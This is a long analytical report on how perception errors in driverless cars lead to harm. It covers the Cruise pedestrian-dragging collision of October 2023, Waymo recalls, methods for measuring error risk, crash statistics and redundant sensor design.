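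The recall report doesn't describe the wrong forecast itself, but there are at least two plausible explanations. Software that expects a towed vehicle to swing back into line would predict that the pickup was about to leave the Waymo's lane. Software that expects a vehicle to travel in the direction of its own length would also be wrong. If a vehicle covers a distance d while pointing at an angle θ to its real direction of travel, such a forecast is wrong sideways by

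d × sin θ

At 10 metres per second and an angle of 10 degrees, the error after two seconds is 20 × sin 10° = 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane. Either assumption could lead a car to predict a clear lane when the pickup was still in it.

Waymo recalled the software on 444 vehicles. Like Cruise in the bus case, it had already installed the correction when it filed the recall.

### Why a whole fleet makes the same mistake

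Two cars with identical software are likely to make the same mistake when they approach the same oddly towed truck in the same way, whereas a second human driver may not repeat the first one's mistake. The second Waymo car had the same software as the first, and the first collision did not correct its forecast.

Suppose 100 human drivers pass a confusing scene, each has a 1% chance of crashing, and their errors are independent. On average there will be one crash. There is a 37% chance of no crash and only about a 0.3% chance of five or more. Now suppose 100 cars share software that fails in 1% of such scenes, and every car meets the scene in the same way. The average is still one crash, but there is a 99% chance of no crash and a 1% chance of 100.

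Real cases fall in between, because two cars never meet a scene in exactly the same way. The bus error depended on where the vehicles were and when the bus braked, so a second car a little further back might have stopped in time. The pickup stayed at the same angle for minutes, which gave other Waymo cars time to meet it in much the same position.

Waymo's cars made more clusters of errors in 2026, when they repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. The Washington Times (2026), citing a report filed with NHTSA, counted five such entries around Phoenix on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. Misperception may not have caused all of these errors. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes them to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards,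 or both.

Shared software also means that one correction can reach every car. Cruise presented this as a great advantage over human drivers, who can't all learn from one driver's mistake overnight. But a correction takes time to develop and test. Waymo began installing its correction for towed vehicles nine days after the Phoenix collisions and finished 23 days later. Rushing is risky because a faulty update spreads as quickly as a good one, and the bus error itself came from an update.

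A correction may also fail. On 6 November 2026, after eight incidents since the start of October, Waymo released an update meant to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones within days of the update. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles and stopped using freeways while it worked on a lasting solution. It had not found one by the end of November.

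### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

The most serious of the 2023 incidents happened at about 9:29 pm on 2 October in central San Francisco. A Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her, stopped briefly and then drove on about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She was seriously injured, and the Nissan's driver fled.

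Cruise hired the consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) published the two reports together, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their scattered timelines into one in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) and read some of the car's speeds from Exponent's graphs. The table draws on Cruise (2024) and Koopman (2024). Times count from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

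| Time | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 s | The Cruise car loses continuous track of her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m from the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
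| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her | braking |
| 1.78 s | It stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 s | It starts to move again | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | It detects a problem with its wheels and begins its final stop | slowing |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good | 0 mph |

The Cruise car's lidar detected the pedestrian more than 38 seconds before the impact, and its software classified and tracked her correctly until the Nissan hit her. The software also correctly predicted that she would walk out of the car's lane in time.

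About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's forecasts for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner compared each forecast only with the Cruise car's path. Exponent found that the system did not check whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might hit each other, so it had no basis for predicting that one of them might end up in the Cruise car's lane.

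The Nissan hit the pedestrian and carried her on its hood and then its roof. The Cruise car's software lost track of her within a second and then identified her only intermittently. The car eventually braked because the software detected something in the road ahead, not because it was still tracking a pedestrian.

### How a frontal impact became a side impact

After a collision, Cruise's software decided whether the car should stay put or pull over out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) on this incident explains that the choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The right response to hitting this pedestrian head-on was an emergency stop, but the software mistook the impact for a less severe collision with the side of the car and pulled over.

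Changes in an object's label, which were so important in Tempe, did not affect this choice. The collision software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians, so it applied its rules for hitting a person even when it couldn't identify what it had hit.

The software got the location of the impact wrong. It determined the location from where it had last tracked the object before the collision, but the pedestrian was so close to the car, and so low, that the lidars could hardly detect her. Koopman describes this as self-occlusion, where parts of the car block its own sensors' view. Only a raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane, was in view. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

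That mistake alone might not have made the car move. The pull-over manoeuvre was supposed to take the car to the outermost lane, where it already was. But the car's map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software concluded that it still had to find an acceptable place to stop.

| Recorded impact | Map of the lane | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Front | right or wrong | stay put |
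| Side | right | stay put, because the car is already in the outermost lane |
| Side | wrong | pull over |

The second row is an inference from Exponent's finding that the car already met the location requirement. Exponent calls the side-impact diagnosis the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Koopman accepts that the map error contributed, but argues that map errors are inevitable and that a system must stay safe despite them.

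### When a minimal risk manoeuvre causes harm

The car stopped for only about a twentieth of a second before starting to pull over. Cruise designed this manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. The purpose was sensible, because another vehicle might hit a car stopped in a traffic lane, and a stranded car can block an ambulance. Cruise had been criticised for blocking streets and interfering with emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design.

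But a manoeuvre that reduces one risk can increase another. Koopman points out that the definition of a minimal risk condition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk overall. Moving to the kerb is usually safer for the car and the traffic behind it, but it can be much more dangerous for someone under the car.

The threshold calculation used earlier for braking also applies here. If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as a short wait, waiting is better whenever the probability that somebody is under the car exceeds about 0.1%. The 1,000 figure is invented, but the probability was far above 0.1% in Cruise's case, because the car had just hit something that its own rules treated as a person and could no longer locate that person.

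Several measurements could have revealed the problem. The car's anti-lock brakes activated when the front wheel ran over the pedestrian. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs under the car but didn't classify or track them. About two seconds after the car started moving again, its traction control activated because her body was resisting the car's motion.

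None of this led the software to conclude that a person was under the car. The car stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. In notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software engineer Dan Luu writes that the system interpreted the mismatch as a failed wheel-speed sensor. The software's planned response to a failed sensor was to stop.

The car stopped because its fault checks flagged a part as broken, although the evidence suggests it wasn't. If the wheels had kept turning together, the car might have travelled up to 100 feet (30 metres), five times as far as it did, while looking for a place to stop.

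#### Would a human have stopped it?

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for approval from Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona before moving again. Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. If the car had stayed where it first stopped, it would have waited only about three seconds for the connection, and somewhat longer for someone to assess the situation.

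It is less certain that remote staff would have made the right decision. According to interview notes quoted by Quinn Emanuel, one operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and said the bumps could be seen and heard. That operator would have had good reason to keep the car still. But Cruise initially rated the incident as a minor collision and took about two hours to raise the rating.

Quinn Emanuel also attributes the decision to pull over to the remote staff's description of a minor collision. This doesn't fit the timing, since the car began to move before the staff had connected. In notes that Luu transcribed from an image in the report, an employee wrote only that the collision was "[d]etected as a minor collision". This could equally refer to the car's software.

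Waiting for remote approval would still have been safer than moving at once, because even an operator who couldn't tell what had happened could have left the car stationary and called for help.

### Whether the first impact was avoidable

Cruise maintains that the Nissan's driver threw the pedestrian into the path of its car, "which unavoidably struck her". Exponent writes more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. It adds that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either.

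Exponent's own measurements cast doubt on the claim about the car. It calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had requested full braking 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed in its lane at that same moment, so a car that waited for her to land would have had to react instantly. Koopman emphasises that the car could physically have stopped, but this is a demanding standard for any system that must first recognise what has landed in front of it.

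The car had much more time if it reacted to the collision in the next lane. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, when the Cruise car was about 23 metres from the eventual point of impact. Suppose that the car had taken a full second to respond and had then braked at only 3 m/s². At 17.6 mph, or 7.9 metres per second, it would have covered

7.9 × 1 + 7.9² / (2 × 3) = 18.3 m

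and stopped almost 5 metres short of her. A human driver would have had to start braking within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact. Exponent expects people to take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest would have succeeded.

The Cruise car's main difficulty, then, was recognising the danger, not stopping once it had done so. Exponent itself names the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter its lane as a contributing factor. Cruise employees thought regulators were unrealistic to expect the car to anticipate this. Predicting exactly where she would land was hard, but the car didn't need to do that to slow down after someone had been hit a few feet away.

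Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating from 5.5 to 13.5 mph earlier, while the pedestrian was walking through its lane. The car sped up because it predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but she could have seen the Nissan and run back. Koopman argues that accelerating towards her may have broken a California rule requiring drivers to slow down or take other necessary precautions near pedestrians in crosswalks.

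Koopman's strongest objection is that after the Nissan hit the pedestrian nearby, the software behaved as if it were "forgetting" her. It understandably lost track of her, because a person tumbling over a car looks very different from someone walking, but that was not evidence that she had gone. A better world model would have kept representing the area where she might be, giving the planner reason to slow down and, after the robotaxi hit her, to stay still.

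Cruise's recall report describes the car as having "braked aggressively" before it hit her. Exponent's data show that braking had slowed the car by only half a mile per hour by the time of contact. According to Koopman, the hard braking came after the impact.

The dragging is easier to judge than the first collision. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Another driver did start the chain of events, as Cruise said, but that doesn't explain why Cruise's own car moved again.

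Koopman's analysis is also limited because it relies on the published reports and assumes that the blacked-out parts of Exponent's report don't contradict the rest. Cruise commissioned both reports while it was trying to regain public trust, so Koopman recommends treating them as the most favourable account the company could give.

### No broken parts, but a recall

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. On the morning of the collision, technicians had cleaned the car's sensors and checked their calibration after the car flagged its right front camera for maintenance. Koopman therefore treats the incident as an example of a functional insufficiency in the design.

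Cruise nevertheless recalled its collision-detection software on 950 systems in November 2023. The company said the same problem could arise after a car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. According to the recall report, the corrected software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total before the October collision. At the higher rate, the chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is

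1 − e^(−5/10) = 39%

and at the lower rate it is about 5%. The collision is therefore compatible with either end of the range, though it would have been bad luck at the lower rate. A fleet that drove 100 million miles a year would have between one and ten such collisions annually, so even a rare error matters in a large fleet.

The day after the collision, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the whole fleet off the road until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the collision an "edge case". California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide.

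If Cruise's later estimate is right, the risk of a repeat during those three weeks was small. But Vogt and West didn't have that estimate when they made their decision, because the company only finished its review of how the error could recur on 23 October. Until then, its driverless cars kept using the same collision software.

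## Measuring how often a perception error becomes a dangerous action

The accuracy of perception software on a test set is a poor guide to how often a car using it will endanger someone, because the danger also depends on whether errors are isolated or come in long runs, and on how the planner responds to them. Researchers have tried to measure how often errors lead to danger using calculations, simulations and crash records, but no method so far gives a reliable rate for real roads.

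### Two detectors with the same score

Developers often score perception software frame by frame, a frame being one camera image or one sweep of the lidar. Suppose two detectors each miss pedestrians in 10% of frames. The first does so at random. The second works perfectly in 90% of encounters with a pedestrian and misses every frame of the other 10%, perhaps because of an unusual coat or posture. Both get the same score. But if the car has ten frames in which to notice someone, the first detector misses the person entirely with a probability of

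0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

and the second with a probability of 1 in 10.

Real detectors fall somewhere in between because, as *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues, whatever makes them miss an object in one frame is often still there in the next. If a detector misses the object in 10% of frames overall, and r is the probability that it misses the object again after missing it in the previous frame, the chance of missing it in all ten frames is 0.1 × r⁹.

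| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Frames missed | Chance of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (random misses) | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 10% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 in 26 |
| 100% | 10% | 1 in 10 |

How many frames the software can miss before the car is unable to stop in time depends on the situation. In the first example, a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. At ten frames per second, the car can no longer stop gently, at 3 m/s², after about six missed frames. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it can still stop in time after nearly 20 missed frames. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) call a set of errors that is long or large enough to cause dangerous behaviour a "hazardous error pattern". One way to specify such a pattern is by the total time the software misses an obstacle as the car approaches it, whether in one stretch or several.

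Detecting an object in every frame isn't always enough either. *The missing link* (2021), which explains how to argue that a perception component is safe, gives the example of software that repeatedly gets an oncoming vehicle's position wrong. The car then misjudges the vehicle's speed and may turn left in front of it. Engineers can measure errors in single frames, but the danger comes from sequences of errors, so the safety argument must include a formula that links the two. That formula may have to change with road conditions.

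### From a confusion matrix to the chance of stopping

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) gives a method for calculating the chance that a car with a correct controller meets a safety requirement when its classifier makes mistakes.

They start with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each label to each type of object. The entry C(i, j) is the share of objects of true type j that the classifier labels i, so each column adds up to 1. One of their examples is:

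| Label given | Truly a pedestrian | Truly another object | Truly empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

Badithela and colleagues' car drives along a road of 65 cells. Its speed is the number of cells it covers in one time step, and can change by at most one unit per step. Beside cell 57 there is a pedestrian, another object or nothing. The car must stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. It must never stop before cell 56. They write these requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

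At every step the classifier outputs a new label, and the controller treats it as true. If the label is "pedestrian", the controller follows a plan that provably stops the car at cell 56. If it is "object", the car slows to a speed of 1 and keeps going, and if it is "empty", the car accelerates to its maximum speed.

For each state, meaning a combination of position and speed, the calculation looks up what the controller would do for each label. The probability of moving from one state to another is the sum of the matrix entries for all the labels that lead there. Together these probabilities form a Markov chain, and standard software can add up the probabilities of all the paths that satisfy the requirement.

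Suppose the car starts in cell 1 at its maximum speed of 10, and there is a pedestrian. Slowing down at every step takes it 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, exactly to cell 56, so it can't afford a single step without slowing. In the first nine steps the labels "pedestrian" and "object" both slow it down, with a combined probability of 12/15. At a speed of 1, only "pedestrian" makes it stop. The chance of stopping in the right place is therefore

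(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.089

or about 9%, although the same controller would always succeed with correct labels. (Badithela and colleagues print 0.895, a slip of the decimal point.) The wrong label "object" does no harm in the first nine steps but makes the car drive past the pedestrian in the tenth. The matrix counts both mistakes alike.

Even a much better classifier would leave a noticeable risk. If it labelled pedestrians correctly 99% of the time and divided the rest equally between the other two labels, the car would stop in 0.995⁹ × 0.99 ≈ 95% of encounters and fail to stop in about one in 20.

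Badithela and colleagues found that the car was generally less likely to stop for the pedestrian when it started faster or had a higher maximum speed. A slow car has more chances to classify the pedestrian correctly, and it would have to get the label wrong several times in a row before it was going too fast to stop. They also varied the classifier's recall, the share of real pedestrians it labels as pedestrians, and its precision, the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are right. Raising recall while lowering precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop unnecessarily, which broke another requirement. Maximising either measure alone could not satisfy all the requirements.

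The method assumes that errors in different steps are independent. In this example, longer-lasting errors would help, because the car needs ten good labels in a row to stop. If the classifier kept its first label throughout the encounter, the car would stop 10/15 = 67% of the time instead of 9%. With the two detectors above, persistent errors were far worse, because a single good frame was enough to notice the pedestrian. Which kind of error is more dangerous therefore depends on what the planner needs.

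The example also has only one stationary object, whose position the car knows, and it uses the same matrix at every distance. Classifiers usually do worse on distant objects, and later versions of the method use a separate matrix for each range of distances. Accuracy can depend just as much on the true state. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applied confusion matrices to a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. The network chose the correct one of five sideways positions in 62% of 11,108 images, but its accuracy ranged from 25% to 84% depending on the true position.

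### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Standard detector scores penalize a missed car in a distant car park about as much as a missed car braking just ahead. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) instead proposes scoring each error by how much it changes a planner's output.

They trained a neural network to predict where a car will drive over the next four seconds, given a map and the true objects around it. It learned from 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths in nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The network assigns a probability to each position on a grid. To test a detector, they run this planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the results:

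PKL = Σ P × log(P / Q)

P is the probability of a position given the true objects, Q is the probability of that position given the detected objects, and the sum covers all positions and future times. PKL stands for planning KL-divergence. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A perfect detector has a PKL of zero.

In a simplified example, the planner can only brake or continue driving. With a pedestrian ahead, it assigns a probability of 95% to braking and 5% to continuing. If the detector misses the pedestrian and these probabilities swap, the PKL is 0.95 × log 19 − 0.05 × log 19 = 2.65. If the detector instead misses a parked car in the distance and the probability of braking falls only to 94%, the PKL is about 0.001. A score that only counts missed objects would be the same for both errors.

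When Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene, the PKL was worse if the missing vehicles were close or fast, while the score normally used for nuScenes hardly changed. They also showed people pairs of errors in the same scene that the two scores ranked differently by danger. Of 730 responses, 79% matched the PKL's ranking. This is moderate support for the PKL, because the respondents were online workers, some of whom seem to have misunderstood the task, and none of the scenes led to a real or simulated crash.

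Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, rescored every entry in the nuScenes detection contest and found that PKL was only "somewhat correlated" with the usual accuracy score. Developers who choose the detector with the highest accuracy score may therefore not get the one that disturbs the planner least.

But a changed plan isn't necessarily a worse one. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) criticises the PKL for assuming that the consequences of an error grow with the change in the car's path. A car that passes a parked van at 1.5 metres instead of 1 metre has changed its path without endangering anyone. The paper therefore uses planners that explicitly score their options, which is closer to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' proposal to judge an estimate by the action it leads to.

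The PKL has two further weaknesses as a measure of risk. It averages a detector's overall score over thousands of short scenes, so one fatal miss would barely change it. It also compares plans made at a single moment, so it can't show whether the next few frames would have corrected the error in time. Checking that requires closed-loop testing, in which the car acts on its plan and then perceives the road again from its new position.

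### Perception errors in simulation

Simulating cameras and lidar realistically takes a lot of computation, so many researchers leave them out. A perception error model replaces the sensors and the perception software with a single module that imitates their errors (*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, 2025). The module can take the simulator's true list of objects, remove or shift some of them, and pass the result to the planner. An early example, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), used two-state Markov chains like the one behind the table above to make vehicles disappear from the list for several frames at a time.

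An error model can closely match a detector's test results and still give a wrong estimate of the risk. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021), several error models seemed to fit the training data about equally well, but the planner's performance differed visibly depending on which one supplied its input. The two detectors with the same 10% miss rate show how this can happen.

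Rare crashes also take many simulations to measure. If a crash happens in one simulation out of 10,000, estimating that rate with a standard error of 1% of its value takes about 100 million runs. Ramamoorthy (2026), in lecture slides titled *Autonomous Vehicles – A Case Study*, describes a remedy called importance sampling. The simulator produces dangerous errors more often than the model predicts, and the researchers correct for this when they count crashes. For example, if a long series of missed detections comes up 100 times as often as the model predicts, each crash that follows it counts as a hundredth of a crash.

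Importance sampling can't find errors that the model doesn't contain. Fränzle warns in *What constitutes a viable statistical guarantee?* that engineers' understanding of why perception fails and how the errors spread through a system "remains fragmentary". A model built from ordinary driving data would probably have left out a case like the towed pickup truck in Phoenix.

### Recent experiments

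*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the recent experiments, corrupted the input of a fixed controller. It ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across its path. The controller looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to reach it. In 9,661 of the runs, the researchers added an error to the controller's list of objects. The other 8,695 had only ordinary sensor noise, and the car crashed in roughly 1% of them.

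| Error added | Odds of a collision, compared with no added error |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Blind region in the field of view | 4.9 times |
| Directions to objects shifted by an angle | 2.5 times |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Delayed information | 1.8 times |
| Positions shifted in a straight line | 1.5 times (could be chance) |
| All errors together | 3.1 times |

Permanent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.9 and intermittent ones by 2.3, as one would expect if the car can recover between errors. An error probability of 50% multiplied the odds by 8.5, while probabilities of 1% and 5% did not change them significantly. A 5% error rate could still be harmful, because the data are compatible with an increase in the odds of up to about 50%.

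The same type of error could be dangerous or harmless, depending on its direction and which vehicle it affected. Shifting directions by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, while the same shift to the left had no significant effect. Errors involving the first vehicle in the cross traffic multiplied the odds by 6.1, but errors involving the third reduced them to about a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout of the intersection and the direction of the traffic. The figures in the table are averages for one intersection and one simple controller, so the ranking could change elsewhere. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) similarly examines how braking conditions change the effect of a perception failure on the chance of an accident.

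The average minimum distance to other vehicles fell from 8.6 to 7.0 metres when errors were added, but the drop was about as large when the probability of an error was 1% as when it was 25%. If the errors alone were responsible, rarer errors should have had a smaller effect. Something else about the runs with added errors may have brought the vehicles closer together, so the collision figures seem more reliable.

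*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) fed the output of real detectors, instead of artificial errors, to two planners and let each drive for 16 seconds at a time in a simulation built from recorded traffic. A drive counted as a success if the car caused no collision, stayed on the road, broke no rule and didn't stall. With the true objects as input, one planner succeeded in 89.7% of drives and the other in 56.8%. Adapting the detectors to the vehicle's own cameras helped the better planner with all three detectors tested, mainly by preventing collisions, and helped the weaker planner with two of them.

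Better detections prevented some collisions, which supports the idea that perception errors cause them. But the weaker planner failed in 43% of drives even with a correct list of objects, so perception errors don't explain all of its failures. The only way to separate perception failures from planning failures is to compare the results with those from true input. The other road users in the simulation followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the car, so some of the failures might not have happened on a real road.

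Open-loop tests, in which the simulated car doesn't act on its plan over time, predict overall driving performance better than they predict safety. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight driving systems on open-loop tests and on closed-loop tests, in which the car does act on its plan. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The open-loop collision score had a correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop driving score, and with eight systems, a correlation that low could easily be chance. The closed-loop score also penalises slow driving, so it doesn't measure safety alone.

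*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) scores detectors with simple geometric rules that need no planner, and checks these scores against collision rates in closed-loop simulation.

### What crash statistics can show

Crash records avoid the problem of realism because they count what happened on actual roads. Waymo publishes the most extensive figures for driverless cars. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The company estimates that average human drivers would have had 3.77 per million miles in the same areas. By that estimate, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, about 180 instead of just over 1,000. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (7 instead of an expected 93) and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

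Waymo's crash figure comes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, whoever was at fault. The figure for human drivers comes from police records for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

Without this last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%, which would not change the conclusion. In Waymo's comparison, its cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, and that figure needs no such adjustment.

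Other limits are harder to correct. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo's cars would do against an attentive driver in a new car. The available mileage data also don't allow an adjustment for time of day. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, as police records do. This leaves out any crash that one of its cars provoked without being hit. The company says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

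An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage across about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer *injury* crashes in Austin through June 2026. Both results could be right because they cover different periods and kinds of crash.

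Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average human drivers on the same kinds of street. They don't refute the claim that a misperception can make correct decision rules cause harm, because people misperceive things too, and a system with a dangerous weakness can still be safer overall if it never drives drunk or looks at a phone.

The statistics don't measure how often this happens either. Waymo sorts its crashes by place, severity and type, such as a collision at an intersection or with a cyclist, but not by cause. Misperception could have caused five of the roughly 180 injury crashes, or 100. The total only sets an upper limit. At the rates Cruise estimated for a repeat of its October 2023 collision, an error would have caused between 3 and 27 crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, too few to stand out in the total.

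Errors that happen to hurt nobody, such as the Waymo cars' entries into closed freeway lanes, don't appear in injury figures at all.

The long record also combines many versions of the software. If an error had caused no injury in 271 million miles, its average rate would very probably be below one injury per 90 million miles. But an update can introduce a new error, as happened before the Cruise car hit the bus. For a version that has driven 10 million miles without such an injury, the same calculation shows only that the rate is probably below one per 3.3 million miles.

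## Designing decisions that tolerate wrong inputs

Perception software will always make some mistakes, so engineers try to stop those mistakes from causing dangerous manoeuvres. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) surveys three ways to do this: building several different channels from sensor to brakes, combining their information, and monitoring the system while it drives. Engineers can also reword the planner's conditions, widen its safety margins or train the perception software differently. Each method works against only some errors.

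### Redundant sensors

Suppose a car has two separate perception channels, and each misses 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians it encounters. If their errors are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian in

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million encounters

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as thick fog. These alone make both channels fail in

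5% × 1/10,000 = 1 in 200,000 encounters

which is 500 times as often. *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes this as a common-cause failure, where one event affects several redundant parts. Eliminating every other kind of miss would hardly improve the second figure.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...*, give a general formula. If each channel fails with a small probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail with a probability of about

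ρp + p²

In experiments with pairs of neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs, the correlation ρ was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks learned from the same images, and still 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from different ones. Giving the networks different designs made almost no difference. The correlation was close to 1 for the images on which the networks were most confident, so a second network's confident answer added very little information.

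Another experiment imitated different sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles. The average correlation between the networks' errors fell to about 0.25. When errors are rare, a correlation of 0.25 means a second channel reduces misses only about fourfold.

These were toy images, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results don't apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ much more from each other. But a company would still have to prove that its channels' errors are nearly independent. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much test data as proving the whole system's safety directly, because the company has to rule out very rare joint failures.

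Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on near-independence to reach their target of one accident per billion hours. They propose three subsystems based on different technologies, each of which decides whether the current situation is dangerous. The car follows the majority. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability p and raises a false alarm with probability p, the chance that the majority makes either error is at most

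6cp²

The number c measures how far two subsystems are from independence, and is 1 if they are independent. With c = 1 and p = 1 in 100,000 per hour, the limit is 0.6 errors per billion hours. The company could then test each subsystem for roughly 100,000 hours instead of testing the whole system for a billion. But if the correlation between errors is 5%, c is about 5,000 and the limit rises to 3,000 errors per billion hours, which is 3,000 times the target.

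They argue that c should be small because different sensors fail differently. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they expect it to make cameras miss objects and lidar report phantom ones. This last argument is only partly right, because fog also weakens lidar echoes from real objects, so a camera and a lidar can both miss the same distant pedestrian.

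The voting rule matters too. Suppose three independent channels each miss 1% of real dangers and raise a false alarm in 1% of safe situations:

| The car brakes if | Dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| any channel reports a danger | 0.0001% | 3% |
| at least two do | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| all three do | 3% | 0.0001% |

Companies differ widely in their use of redundancy. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo and Zoox combine cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla uses only cameras. Mobileye, where Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed their proposal, has two independent subsystems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar.

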